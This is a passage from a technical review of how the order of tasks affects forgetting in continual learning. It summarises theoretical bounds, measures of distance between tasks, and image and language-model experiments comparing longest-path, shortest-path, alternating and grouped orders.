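The first row is a lower bound for the worst set of tasks, with d = k + 1, and the other rows are upper bounds for any set. Values above 1 give no information. The regression and image experiments suggest that greedy orders are better than random ones in typical cases, and the table does not show otherwise. For greedy orders with repetition, the gap between 1/k^(1/3) and 1/k may exist only because nobody has found the best proof yet.

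Schliserman and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, found a simpler proof of the 1/k rate and applied it to forgetting on the tasks that the model has seen. They use half the squared error as the loss on each task and bound expected forgetting by 10R²‖w*‖²/k when the weights start at zero, where R is the largest norm of any task's input matrix. For tasks whose solution sets are curved or have edges, as in some forms of linear classification, their bound has an extra factor that grows with log² k.

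Both 1/k proofs assume that each task is drawn independently, so the model can train on one task twice and never train on another. They do not directly cover the usual case in continual learning, where the model trains on each task once in shuffled order. The 13/√k bound still applies to that case.

### Repeating the same cycle

A cyclic order goes through all the tasks repeatedly in a fixed sequence. Yu and Diakonikolas analysed it for tasks with one example each, where it is the original Kaczmarz method. Their bound on the squared error after k full cycles falls in proportion to 1/k and grows with the correlations between tasks, measured by the cosines of the angles between their input vectors. If all the input vectors are perpendicular, the model solves every task in the first cycle.

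An earlier bound, from work motivated by continual learning, did not depend on these angles and grew with the square of the number of tasks. For 100 tasks whose input vectors have pairwise cosines of 0.1, the new bound is about 100 times smaller. The exact form of the result also depends on the order of tasks within the cycle, so a better order can speed up convergence even when every task is repeated.

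The analysis also explains why a fixed cycle can beat random draws when the tasks have little in common. With 100 perpendicular tasks, one cycle of 100 steps fits them all. After 100 random draws with repetition, the model has missed about 37 tasks on average, and training on the others teaches it nothing about the missed ones.

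## Measuring the distance between tasks, and image experiments that order tasks by it

Unlike greedy rules, the longest-path order and the rule of learning the least typical tasks first need a table of distances between tasks. In the linear models, the researchers set these distances when they generated the tasks. Nobody knows the ideal weights or hidden factors behind a set of photographs, so for real networks researchers have to measure the distances using trained models.

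### Distances between trained networks

Bell and Lawrence (2022), in *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning*, measure distance by curvature. They train a separate network on each task, all from the same starting weights. For the network trained on task j they then compute two quantities. The Hessian H_j is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on task j, and it describes how sharply that loss curves upward in each direction around the trained weights. The gradient g_k belongs to another task, k, but they compute it at the same weights. The distance from j to k is

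c(j, k) = g_k · H_j g_k

The distance c(j, k) estimates how much the start of training on task k harms task j. A training step of size η on k moves the weights by −ηg_k, which changes the loss on j by about −η(g_j · g_k) + ½η² × c(j, k). After full training on j, the gradient g_j is close to zero, so only the curvature term is left. Suppose the loss on j has curvature 10 along one weight and 0.1 along another. A gradient of length 1 gives a distance of 10 along the first weight and 0.1 along the second, so a step of the same length raises the loss on j a hundred times as much along the first.

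The Hessian of a network with a million weights would have a trillion entries, but software can compute the product H_j g_k without forming the matrix, using a small multiple of the computation needed for a gradient. The distance c(j, k) generally differs from c(k, j), so it depends on the order of the two tasks. Because g_k appears twice in c(j, k), a large value can mean either that task k moves the weights in sensitive directions or that g_k is large.

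Li and Hiratani measure how well a network trained on one task performs on another without further training. They take the loss on task B of a network trained only on A and divide it by the same network's loss on B when the labels are shuffled at random. Call this ratio e(A→B). The similarity is then

similarity of A and B = 1 − ½ × [√e(A→B) + √e(B→A)]

If the two ratios are 0.64 and 0.36, their square roots are 0.8 and 0.6, and the similarity is 0.3. Transfer at chance level in both directions gives a similarity of 0, and transfer worse than chance gives a negative similarity. The square roots come from the linear model, where a network trained on A has (1 − a)² times an untrained network's error on B if the tasks have identical outputs and input similarity a. The square root of that ratio is 1 − a.

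For five tasks, this method takes five training runs and 20 cross-tests, while trying all 120 orders would take 600 training runs. The method also needs only the network's outputs, so it would work on a model whose weights are inaccessible.

Because the tasks share their output units, the similarity between two tasks depends on which class is assigned to which unit, and that assignment is arbitrary. A network that has learned to separate cats from ships will tend to do well on frogs and trucks if "frog" uses the unit that "cat" used, and badly if "truck" does. Swapping the two assignments changes the sign of the similarity, even though the photographs are the same.

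*Toward Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Nguyen, Achille and colleagues, 2019) measures the distance between tasks with Task2Vec, a method that turns a dataset into a list of numbers. Task2Vec passes the images through a pretrained network, trains only a new classification layer on top, and then measures how sensitive the predictions are to each of the pretrained network's filters. Tasks that rely on the same filters get similar lists. Swapping a task's two labels hardly changes its list, which suits the paper's experiments because each task has its own output layer.

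### From a distance table to an order

Suppose four tasks have the following distances, each equal to 1 minus the similarity.

| | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| B | 0.2 | | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.4 | | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | | 2.0 |

Only 12 of the 24 orders need checking, since reversing an order does not change its length. The order A, B, C, D is the shortest, at 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.9. The longest is B, D, A, C, at 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.4, which uses the three largest distances in the table. The average over all orders is 1.65.

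The order B, D, A, C and its reverse have the same length, so length cannot be used to choose between them. Task C has the smallest total distance, which makes it the most typical, so the advice to end on a typical task favours B, D, A, C. Following that advice strictly, from the largest total to the smallest, would instead give D, A, B, C. That order has a length of only 1.4 because it puts A next to the very similar B, so the two rules can conflict even on a small table.

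If the distance between two tasks depends on which comes first, as it does with curvature, each of the 24 orders of four tasks has its own total distance. Adding up distances requires no training, so a computer can check all 3,628,800 orders of ten tasks. Much longer sequences need approximate methods like those used for the travelling salesman problem.

### Why two small steps already depend on their order

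Order matters even if the model takes only one step on each of two tasks. Let g_A, g_B, H_A and H_B be the gradients and Hessians at the starting weights. A step on A moves the weights by −ηg_A. By then the gradient of B has changed to about g_B − ηH_B g_A, so the step on B moves the weights by −ηg_B + η²H_B g_A. In the opposite order, the extra part is η²H_A g_B. Everything else cancels, which leaves

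(weights after A then B) − (weights after B then A) ≈ η² × (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

Mathematicians call the expression in brackets the Lie bracket of the two tasks' gradient fields.

The two-weight model from the start of the report gives an example. Task 1 requires the two weights to add up to 2, and task 2 requires the first weight to equal 2. With half the squared error as the loss, a step size of 0.1 and a start at (0, 0), one step on task 1 and then one on task 2 leads to (0.38, 0.20). The opposite order leads to (0.38, 0.18). The gap of (0, 0.02) is exactly 0.1² times the bracket, which is (0, 2). Full training in the two orders ended at (2, 1) and (2, 0), so the final gap has the same direction and is 50 times as large.

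Suppose two linear tasks have one example each, with input vectors x_A and x_B of length 1 at an angle φ, and prediction errors e_A and e_B. The bracket is then cos φ × (e_A x_B − e_B x_A). It is zero when the inputs are perpendicular, because the tasks do not interact, and also when the inputs are identical and the errors are equal, because the tasks are then the same. The order of the tasks matters between these two extremes.

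Dherin (2023), in *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning*, found the bracket while looking for a smooth path that closely follows two successive training steps on different tasks. Such a path lowers both losses and tends toward flat regions, where small changes to the weights raise the losses only slightly. The bracket appears as an extra term that can push the path away from those regions. Dherin conjectured that it may be linked to catastrophic forgetting but ran no experiments.

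### Predicting forgetting without the old data

In *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (November 2026), Kwapong tested that conjecture on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, each split into five two-class tasks. For each of the 20 ordered pairs of tasks, a small network learned the first task and then the second, with five random starts, which gives 100 runs per setting.

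A network that learns task A last ends close to the best weights for A. The rise in A's loss from learning task B afterwards should therefore nearly equal the difference in A's loss between the two training orders. The two quantities had a rank correlation of 0.96 to 1.00, where 1 means that they put the runs in exactly the same order. Kwapong describes this result as close to true by construction. For two tasks, then, predicting forgetting and predicting the effect of order are the same problem.

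Kwapong asked the harder question of whether the bracket, which describes a single step, could predict the forgetting caused by hundreds of steps. Computing the bracket normally requires the data of both tasks. Kwapong instead stored a summary when training on A finished: the weights, A's gradient, and the 20 directions in which A's loss curves most. With this summary and B's data, a program can approximate the bracket during the first 20 steps of training on B, about 5% of the total. Kwapong compared this approximation with the penalty from elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a standard method that discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. The experiment used the penalty only to predict forgetting.

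The table gives each signal's rank correlation with the forgetting of A.

| Data and network | Separate outputs: bracket | Separate outputs: EWC | Shared outputs: bracket | Shared outputs: EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained features | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-10, small network from scratch | −0.12 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.47 |

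When each task had its own output units, the bracket clearly predicted forgetting better than EWC in three of the four settings. In those three, it also did at least as well as re-testing the network on A's data after the same 20 steps, which gave 0.81, 0.33 and 0.68. The network has forgotten little of A by that point, so a re-test has little to detect. However, the average loss of accuracy in these three settings was only about one point.

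When the tasks shared their outputs, average forgetting was between 19 and 35 points and the bracket lost its advantage. The weights move far from their old position within a few steps, so a summary made there no longer describes the loss on A. Enlarging the summary from 20 directions to 100 did not fix this.

In the fourth setting, the network reached only 78% accuracy on each task alone. When training switched from A to B, the gradient on A was still 94% as large as the gradient on B (with separate outputs), compared with 4% to 7% in the other settings. Much of the damage came from training on B moving the network back up the slope of A's loss, which it had not finished descending. The bracket does not measure this effect.

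Kwapong also trained networks on all five tasks in random orders. With separate outputs, the bracket beat EWC on MNIST (0.58 against 0.41) and on the CIFAR-10 features (0.68 against 0.53), and roughly tied with it on Fashion-MNIST. A direct estimate of the rise in loss, from the same stored summary, beat both on the two MNIST-style datasets. The summary needs 22 numbers per weight, which would be a lot for a large model, while EWC needs 2. These experiments all used plain gradient descent, and none used the bracket to choose an order or reduce forgetting.

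### Longest, random and shortest paths

Bell and Lawrence used measured distances between tasks to choose their order. They began with tasks whose true distances they knew. Each task was to sort images of striped patterns, called gratings, into two classes, and the tasks differed in the typical angle and spacing of the stripes and in the rule that separated the classes.

In a first experiment with three tasks, swapping the second and third changed average forgetting by 11 percentage points and average accuracy by 6, over 21 sets of tasks. With six tasks, reordering the tasks changed the results significantly more than retraining in the same order from a new random start.

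They then computed the shortest and longest paths through 20 sets of gratings tasks, using the true task parameters. Contrary to their expectation, the longest path had 5.6 points less forgetting than the shortest. Neither differed significantly from a random order.

Four more tests used the curvature distance, which can be computed without knowing the true parameters. The gratings and MNIST tests used a small fully connected network, and the two CIFAR tests used ResNet-18, a standard image network. Each MNIST and CIFAR-10 set had five two-class tasks with randomly drawn classes, and each CIFAR-100 set had ten. The table gives the differences in average forgetting, in percentage points.

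| Data | Task sets | Longest minus shortest | Longest minus random | Shortest minus random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratings | 17 | −6.5 | −2.1 | +4.7 |
| MNIST | 10 | −9.8 | −5.3 | +4.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −10.5 | −4.3 | +6.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 18 | −3.5 | −2.6 | +0.9 |

Training on tasks in the longest-path order led to significantly less forgetting than the shortest-path order in all four tests, but significantly less than a random order only on MNIST. The paper gives the CIFAR-10 difference between longest and shortest as 0.105 in its results table and 0.011 in its text. The table above uses 0.105, which agrees with the other two CIFAR-10 differences (4.3 + 6.3 = 10.6).

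Bell and Lawrence report one-sided tests, which look for a difference in one direction only, although they had predicted the opposite direction. Two-sided tests would double the p-values. The longest path would still beat the shortest in all four tests, even after correcting for three comparisons per dataset. The one significant win over a random order, on MNIST, would no longer be significant, because its p-value would rise from 0.0096 to about 0.019, above the corrected threshold of about 0.017.

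The difference between the longest and shortest task orders was three times as large with five tasks on CIFAR-10 as with ten on CIFAR-100. Bell and Lawrence had hoped for a larger effect in longer sequences and list this result as a significant limitation. The comparison does not isolate the effect of length, because the datasets also differ.

They attribute the reversal to the longest path keeping neighbouring tasks well separated, which may reduce the overlap between the features the network uses for them, but they did not test this explanation. The reversal seems odd given the later work on the bracket. Kwapong found that when the network had learned the old task well, the length of H_A g_B alone predicted forgetting about as well as the whole bracket, and larger values meant more forgetting. The curvature distance also multiplies the new task's gradient by the old task's Hessian, so with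 only two tasks, the longest-path rule would choose the order with the larger estimated damage.

Both findings can be right, because Kwapong compared different pairs of tasks, while every order of a fixed set contains the same pairs. Two tasks that conflict will conflict whether or not they are neighbours. The order changes how many tasks come between them and how many come after both. Curvature at the first step contains no information about either number, so the case for the longest path has to come from a theory of whole sequences, such as Li and Hiratani's linear model.

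### Tests of both rules on clothing and photographs

Li and Hiratani tested the longest-path and least-typical-first rules with their own similarity measure. They trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers on Fashion-MNIST and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with five passes over each task's data. For each dataset, they made 100 sets of five two-class tasks by pairing ten classes at random. They compared each rule with its opposite and with the average of 30 random orders, measuring final accuracy over all the tasks rather than forgetting.

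On all three datasets, learning the least typical tasks first beat the opposite order, and the longest path beat the shortest. Both also beat the random average, and learning the least typical first did slightly better than the longest path. The results were similar when each task had five classes instead of two. On CIFAR-10, they were also nearly identical when similarity was estimated from training images, so the rules did not need test images to work.

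This comparison with random orders was more sensitive than Bell and Lawrence's. They used 10 to 18 task sets with one random order each, and a single random order can happen to be long or short. Averaging over 30 orders removes most of that noise, and using 100 sets makes a small advantage easier to detect. The two groups' results are therefore compatible with a real but modest advantage over random order.

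Li and Hiratani also tested sequences of three, five and seven tasks on CIFAR-100. The share of task sets in which the least-typical-first order beat its opposite grew with the number of tasks, as the linear model predicts. The share for the longest path did not clearly grow, which they suggest is because it was already high with three tasks.

### Tests of alternation on MNIST

Lin and colleagues tested their advice on tasks in which a five-layer network had to decide whether a digit belongs to a particular group, such as 4, 5, 6 and 7. Two tasks were similar if their groups shared many digits. The network trained on each task for 600 passes over only 200 images.

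The first experiments tested whether less similarity can reduce forgetting. With four tasks, only the second task's group varied, sharing anywhere from none to all of its digits with the first task's group. Forgetting rose as the overlap grew, which fits the negative coefficient for the first two positions in the formula. With only two tasks, more overlap reduced forgetting, as the formula also predicts.

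They then tested order directly, with three choices of digit groups for each test and three random starts:

- **One odd task among six.** Five tasks used the same group and one used another. In all three cases, forgetting was lowest when the odd task came in the first half of the sequence.
- **Two categories of two tasks.** They tried all six orders. In all three cases, the order with the least forgetting was an alternating one.

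Only one of the two alternating orders, ABAB and BABA, was always among the best. In the linear theory, the two are equal when the ideal weights of both categories have the same length, so any difference between them must come from something else, perhaps that one group of digits is harder to learn.

Three cases is a small sample. If order had no effect, the odd task's best position would still fall in the first half in all three cases about one time in eight, and an alternating order would come out best in all three about one time in 27. Lin and colleagues also scaled forgetting by the worst order in each case, so the results do not show how many percentage points of accuracy depended on the order. The tests measured forgetting, not final error, so they do not show whether alternation produced better final models or only made the models fit each task less well at first.

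### A study that compared many orders of the same tasks

Nguyen and colleagues studied a related question three years before Bell and Lawrence. For each sequence of tasks, they added up the Task2Vec distances between consecutive tasks (the path length) and compared the total with the final error rate. They used sequences of five two-class tasks from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tested three methods designed to limit forgetting. Synaptic intelligence (SI) penalises changes to important weights, variational continual learning (VCL) uses a Bayesian version of the same idea, and coreset VCL also keeps a few old examples.

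They first drew 120 sequences with different tasks. On CIFAR-10, sequences with longer paths had slightly higher error (correlations of 0.30 for SI and 0.21 for VCL), while on MNIST there was no significant relation. But the sequences also differed in how hard their tasks were, and difficulty correlated much more strongly with error (0.86 and 0.69 on CIFAR-10).

To remove that influence, they ran one fixed set of five tasks in all 120 possible orders. The correlations below are between path length and final error, and an asterisk marks statistical significance. The MNIST columns differ in network size.

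| Method | MNIST, two layers of 256 units | MNIST, 50 units | MNIST, 20 units | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SI | −0.07 | −0.04 | 0.05 | −0.25* |
| VCL | 0.03 | −0.20* | −0.21* | −0.17 |
| Coreset VCL | −0.08 | −0.26* | −0.16 | |

Four of the 11 correlations are significantly negative, meaning that longer paths had lower error, and none is significantly positive. This fits the longest-path rule, but the effect is too weak to give much reason to rely on the rule, since a correlation of −0.26 accounts for less than 7% of the variation in error between orders. The significance tests also cover only that one set of tasks, so other sets might behave differently.

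Two CIFAR-10 orders suggest why the distances between neighbouring tasks alone predict so little. The better order was bird/truck, airplane/deer, cat/truck, deer/ship and car/bird. Under VCL, learning cat/truck and car/bird each raised the error on the task just before it but lowered the error on bird/truck, which shares a class with both. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a good measure should include the distances from each task to all the tasks before it. Li and Hiratani's formula for final error includes these distances.

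### What small two-class tasks can show

Placing dissimilar tasks next to each other has helped under different training setups. Bell and Lawrence trained for 1,000 to 3,000 passes per task and Li and Hiratani for five, with different networks and distances, and both found that long paths did better than short ones. Tsipory and colleagues also found an advantage for greedy orders on 50 two-class tasks from CIFAR-100.

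Bell and Lawrence, Li and Hiratani, and Lin and colleagues all used networks in which every task shares the same outputs, while Nguyen and colleagues used separate outputs and found much weaker effects of order. The bracket experiments suggest a reason. On the same images, sharing the outputs increased average forgetting from a few points at most to between 19 and 35, so there is far more forgetting for order to affect. The methods that Nguyen and colleagues chose also reduce forgetting on their own, which leaves even less for order to affect.

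When tasks share outputs and have two classes each, a distance between them partly measures whether they happen to assign labels compatibly. Where incompatible labels are the main conflict, a developer could remove it by relabelling the classes, which is simpler than reordering the tasks. Language tasks such as writing code and summarising German text differ mostly in their inputs and the skills they require, and experiments with pairs of CIFAR classes provide little evidence about such differences.

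The tasks within each set were about the same size and came from one dataset, and no one tested the path rules on sequences of more than ten tasks. These experiments are good evidence that the shortest path is a poor choice for small image tasks with shared outputs, but weaker evidence that the longest path improves on a random order by enough to justify measuring distances.

### Tests on language models

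No published work seems to have tested the longest-path or least-typical-first rule on a large language model. Li and Hiratani name language models, robotics and deep reinforcement learning as areas for future tests. The closest work uses the Lie bracket and does not measure distances.

Rukhovich, Podolskiy and Piontkovskaya (2025), in *Commute Your Domains*, trained a small GPT-2 model on English and Russian text. From each of four points in training, they spent 4,000 steps on a mix weighted toward one language and then 4,000 on a mix weighted toward the other, keeping the total amount of each language the same. The model generally ended up better at the language with the larger share at the end and worse at the other. The bracket correctly predicted the direction of these changes at three of the four starting points, but its estimates of their size were noisy.

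In *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, Sweeney (2026) used the bracket to predict which of two kinds of text, A or B, a language model should train on first to do best on a third kind, E. The prediction is given by the sign of the bracket multiplied by E's gradient. Sweeney tested this on four models with between one and eight billion weights. With one training step per kind of text, the predictions were right in 82% to 92% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 61% to 78% for a baseline that used only the alignment between gradients.

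The prediction became less accurate as training went on. In 1,020 trials with Llama-3.2-1B using plain gradient descent, it was right 93% of the time after one step, 82% after 20 steps and 65% after 50. With AdamW, a common optimiser for language models, it was right only 57% of the time after 20 steps, when guessing would give 50%. Most of the experiments trained only 1% to 2% of each model's weights, in its last layer.

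Sweeney extends the method to many sources by scoring every pair and ranking the sources by their total scores. In a test on 85 programming languages, with Python as the target and one step per language, the resulting order did better than about 99% of 500 random orders. The method needs only one extra curvature computation per source, so it scales much better than trying out different orders.

These experiments measured transfer and not forgetting, because the model had not already learned the target. Sweeney points out that the target could instead be an ability that the model already has and should keep, and the method could then be used to choose the order that causes the least forgetting. The steep loss of accuracy over 50 steps suggests that a developer would have to recompute the scores many times during an ordinary fine-tuning run.

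## Conditions under which similar tasks should be learned close together

Most of the linear models and image experiments so far favour placing dissimilar tasks next to each other, or at least do not favour placing similar ones together. A smaller group of results does favour placing similar tasks together, most recently the October 2026 single-pass analysis by Cao and colleagues.

### Why the single-pass bounds favour different orders

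Cao and colleagues start from one pass of SGD over the n examples of a task. If the loss is strongly convex, the pass multiplies the expected squared distance to that task's optimal weights by at most (1 − γμ)^n, apart from noise. Here γ is the step size and μ the minimum curvature. Forgetting depends on a different distance, the one to the optimal weights of an earlier task i. To convert one distance into the other, they apply the inequality (x + y)² ≤ 2x² + 2y² twice, and each use doubles the factor. With all distances squared, the result is

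new distance to i ≤ q × old distance to i + (q + 2) × d(i, new task) + noise, where q = 4(1 − γμ)^n

Each time the model learns another task, the bound multiplies an old deviation by q. With a step size of 0.01, q falls below 1 once each task has about 1,390 examples if the curvature is 0.1, or about 13,900 if it is 0.01.

If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, a pass is not guaranteed to shrink the distance by a fixed fraction. The same argument, with an adjustable form of the inequality, then replaces q with a factor ρ > 1 and q + 2 with 4ρ/(ρ − 1). Unlike q, ρ is not a property of the training. The bound holds for every ρ > 1, so one can choose the value that makes it smallest.

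Cao and colleagues consider six tasks in which one pair is similar (squared distance 0.1) and every other pair is dissimilar (squared distance 1). The pairs' coefficients add up to the same total in any order, so the distance part of the bound is lowest when the similar pair has the largest coefficient. The table gives the similar pair's coefficient, without its constant factor, for orders in which one of the two similar tasks comes first.

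| Position of the other similar task | q = 0.5 | ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0625 | 46 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 36 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 28 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 18 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 |

When q is below 1, old deviations shrink with every new task, so differences that involve the last task matter most. The two similar tasks should then be far apart, with one of them last. When q or ρ is above 1, old deviations grow in the bound, so differences among the early tasks matter most and the two similar tasks should come first.

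Learning the similar pair early lowers the bound more than learning the two tasks next to each other. With ρ = 2, the coefficient is 28 for positions 1 and 4 but 10 for positions 3 and 4, so if one similar task stays in fourth place, the bound is lower when the other is further away. For two equal categories, however, the bound is lower when the tasks are grouped into blocks by category.

An exact calculation shows how misleading that can be. Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0. The best value is 1 for A tasks and −1 for B tasks, all examples of a task have the same quadratic loss, and one pass moves the weight halfway to the task's best value. Then (1 − γμ)^n is 0.5, q is 2, and there is no noise. The theorem covers this case, and the table compares its bound with the actual result.

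| Order | Upper bound on forgetting | Exact forgetting | Exact final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AABB | 75 | 1.33 | 1.32 |
| ABAB | 97 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| ABBA | 107 | 0.84 | 1.04 |

The bound ranks the three orders in the reverse of their true ranking. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the preference for q above 1 comes from their inequalities and not from SGD. The theory therefore gives no dependable reason to keep similar tasks together, and the evidence for doing so has to come from their experiments.

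### What happened in single-pass networks

Experiments by Cao and colleagues support learning similar tasks close together. They trained small networks on two similar and four dissimilar tasks, and forgetting grew as they moved the second similar task away from the first. Forgetting also grew with the amount of data per task. According to the theory, more data lowers q and should eventually make it better to space similar tasks apart, but they report no such switch.

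In the variant described earlier, where the two similar tasks had the same classes or the same pixel shuffle, a larger gap between them also lowered final accuracy. Backward transfer was unusual because it was positive in most of these runs, meaning that later training improved the earlier tasks on average. On permuted MNIST, it was positive at every gap, falling from +5.9 points with the similar tasks side by side to +5.3 with four tasks between them. On Split CIFAR-100, it fell from +2.0 to −0.5.

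This is probably because the networks had barely started to learn. With 2,000 examples per task in batches of 128, each task received about 16 weight updates. A second task with the same classes then nearly continues the first, and it may help most when it comes before other tasks have changed the weights. The linear models that do better with dissimilar neighbours all train on each task until the error stops falling. Li and Hiratani's image networks, which made five passes over each task, also did better with dissimilar neighbours. It is therefore plausible that similar tasks should be kept together when training is very short, but nobody seems to have varied the length of training while holding the task orders fixed.

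A second experiment by Cao and colleagues does little to settle the dispute because its result fits both theories. They made one task progressively less similar to the first task, and final accuracy on permuted MNIST fell from 75.1% to 70.2%. But they always trained the changing task last, and the formula of Lin and colleagues also predicts more forgetting when the last task becomes less similar to the others.

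### Similar inputs and similar answers

Two tasks can be similar in their inputs or in the answers they require, and these two kinds of similarity have different effects. Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, call them feature similarity and readout similarity. They give the example of two tasks on handwritten digits, one separating odd digits from even ones and the other separating digits up to 4 from larger ones. Both tasks can use the same features, but they map those features to answers differently. If one output unit stood for "odd" in the first task and "up to 4" in the second, the network would have to change its answer for six of the ten digits.

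In Hiratani's two-task model, similar inputs with dissimilar outputs do far more harm than dissimilar inputs with similar outputs. Even when the outputs are related, the first task helps the second most when input similarity equals output similarity. For example, if the output similarity is 0.5, learning the first task removes 25% of the initial error on the second when the input similarity is also 0.5, but none when the inputs are identical. When input similarity exceeds output similarity, the familiar inputs produce large outputs, and too much of each output is wrong for the new task.

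Hiratani found the same asymmetry in a network trained on a version of permuted MNIST in which the targets depend on hidden factors. Shuffling the pixels between tasks left performance on the old task high. Changing the relation between the hidden factors and the targets reduced both transfer and retention to below chance.

This distinction gives the clearest theoretical condition for keeping similar tasks together. Recall the four tasks on two branches in Li and Hiratani's model, where the input similarity is 0.5 within a branch and 0.25 between branches. Their formula gives these final errors:

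| Required outputs | AABB | ABAB | ABBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical across tasks | 0.314 | 0.232 | 0.214 |
| Unrelated across tasks | 0.738 | 0.772 | 0.795 |

When the outputs are unrelated, the ranking reverses and blocks (AABB) are best. The first task of each branch is then forgotten most, because the second task with similar inputs overwrites it. In AABB only one task follows the first B task, while in the other two orders two tasks follow it and each causes some forgetting.

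If all pairs of tasks have the same output similarity, blocks are best when that similarity is below about 0.30, ABAB is best from there to about 0.57, and ABBA is best above that. Blocks leave 4% less error than ABAB when the outputs are unrelated, but 36% more when they are identical, so a developer who does not know the tasks' output similarity risks more by grouping them than by alternating.

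Methods that protect old weights can make this choice less important. In Hiratani's model, switching off a random share of the inputs for each task lowers the effective input similarity, which improves retention but can reduce transfer. A penalty based on the full Fisher information, which measures how strongly the predictions depend on each combination of weights, preserves the first task perfectly at any level of similarity and does not reduce transfer. The version that treats each weight separately needs less computation but is much less robust.

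### Why half-similar tasks can be the worst neighbours

According to Cao and colleagues, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu found in 2021 experiments that forgetting was greatest when tasks were moderately similar. Lee and colleagues derived the same effect that year for tasks that rely on similar features.

In the projection picture of Evron and colleagues, forgetting is also greatest at intermediate similarity. If two tasks' solution lines cross at an angle θ and the weights are at distance 1 from the crossing point after the first task, learning the second leaves a squared error of cos²θ × sin²θ on the first. This error is zero when the tasks are identical or perpendicular, and largest (0.25) at 45 degrees. Hiratani's formula has the same shape when the answers are identical.

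These results are about pairs of tasks, so they do not by themselves give an order for a longer sequence. They also make it risky to generalise from one kind of similar pair. In the main accuracy experiment of Cao and colleagues, the similar tasks were the same task with new images, which is the harmless extreme of similarity. The advantage of learning such tasks early and close together may not extend to tasks that are only half alike.

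### Tasks whose inputs vary more

Task order can also affect forgetting for reasons unrelated to either kind of similarity. Ding, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Forgetting in Continual Learning with Linear Regression*, analysed SGD both with more weights than examples and with fewer. They found that, given enough data, forgetting tends to increase when tasks whose data have larger covariance eigenvalues, which measure how widely the inputs vary along different directions, come later. Simulations with linear models and deep networks supported the result, and a suitable step size also reduced forgetting.

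One reason may be that SGD reduces an error faster along directions in which the inputs vary more, so a task with large eigenvalues can move the weights further in the same number of steps. If that task comes late, few tasks remain to correct the change. But more varied inputs also make any error on that task larger, so speed alone does not determine which order is better.

Models that train every task to a perfect fit do not capture this effect on the weights, because multiplying all of a task's inputs and targets by ten leaves the set of perfect fits unchanged, so training stops at the same point.

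The finding favours learning tasks with large eigenvalues early, regardless of which tasks come before or after them. It also complicates comparisons between orders that group similar tasks and orders that separate them. Unless the tasks' inputs have similar spread, an order chosen for similarity may do better or worse simply because of which tasks come last.

### Class-incremental studies that change the tasks themselves

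In class-incremental experiments, researchers usually order the classes and cut the list into tasks of equal size, so changing the order changes which classes each task contains as well as which tasks are neighbours. Tsipory and colleagues use this to explain two studies that seem to favour learning similar tasks next to each other. They argue that each task in those studies combines very different classes, which probably leads training to flatter regions of the loss and to features that transfer better. If so, the benefit comes from the mix of classes within each task.

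In *On Class Orderings for Incremental Learning* (2020), Masana, Twardowski and van de Weijer trained a network on all 100 classes of CIFAR-100 at once and counted how often it mistook each class for every other. They used a search program to order the classes based on these counts, then cut each ordering into ten tasks of ten classes. The "maximum confusion" order places easily confused classes next to each other, so they often share a task. The "minimum confusion" order groups rarely confused classes in the same task and puts the most easily confused ones toward opposite ends of the sequence.

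The explanation is right that the tasks changed, but the results give little support for learning similar tasks close together. When the network kept no old images, the minimum-confusion order and two random orders gave the best final accuracy, and the maximum-confusion order was among the worst.

Masana and colleagues also tested five methods that store 20 images per class. The table shows percent accuracy after the last task, averaged over ten runs. "Equal task confusion" is a variant of maximum confusion that accounts for the boundaries between tasks.

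| Method | Random | Maximum confusion | Equal task confusion | Minimum confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LwF | 24.8 | 32.6 | 31.6 | 25.4 |
| iCaRL | 33.8 | 35.4 | 35.4 | 33.4 |
| BiC | 39.3 | 37.5 | 38.6 | 40.1 |
| LUCIR | 27.2 | 28.9 | 31.9 | 27.7 |
| IL2M | 38.2 | 38.5 | 38.3 | 36.8 |

The best evidence for grouping similar classes comes from learning without forgetting (LwF), a method that discourages changes in the network's outputs for old classes. Grouping raised its accuracy by 7.8 points over a random order, more than twice the standard deviation of either result. For BiC, which corrects the network's bias toward new classes, grouping lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, a difference within the spread across runs.

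Tsipory and colleagues' argument about mixed tasks thus explains only some of this paper's results. Mixed tasks did well when the network stored no images, but LwF with stored images did best when similar classes shared a task. Grouping similar classes lets the network compare them directly while it has the data for both, and this advantage could exist whatever the order of the tasks. Masana and colleagues recommend no particular order and advise comparing methods on several orders.

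*Lifelong Learning with Task-Specific Adaptation* (2025) appears to provide evidence against learning dissimilar tasks one after another. The researchers ran LwF on ten CIFAR-100 tasks and used the dataset's 20 broad categories to group similar classes within each task. This made the tasks differ more from one another, and both forgetting and accuracy loss were significantly higher than with alphabetical and random class orders. The comparison has the same flaw as the others, because the tasks in the three orders do not contain the same classes.

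A cleaner test keeps the tasks fixed and changes only their order. The 2019 Task2Vec study did this, and its results slightly favoured placing dissimilar tasks next to each other. Tsipory and colleagues know of one class-incremental study, by Yang and Li, that contradicts their findings. They suspect its design is the reason, because the first task contained a random half of all the classes, so the model had already learned much of the problem before the order of the remaining tasks could matter.

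### Studies whose aim is transfer

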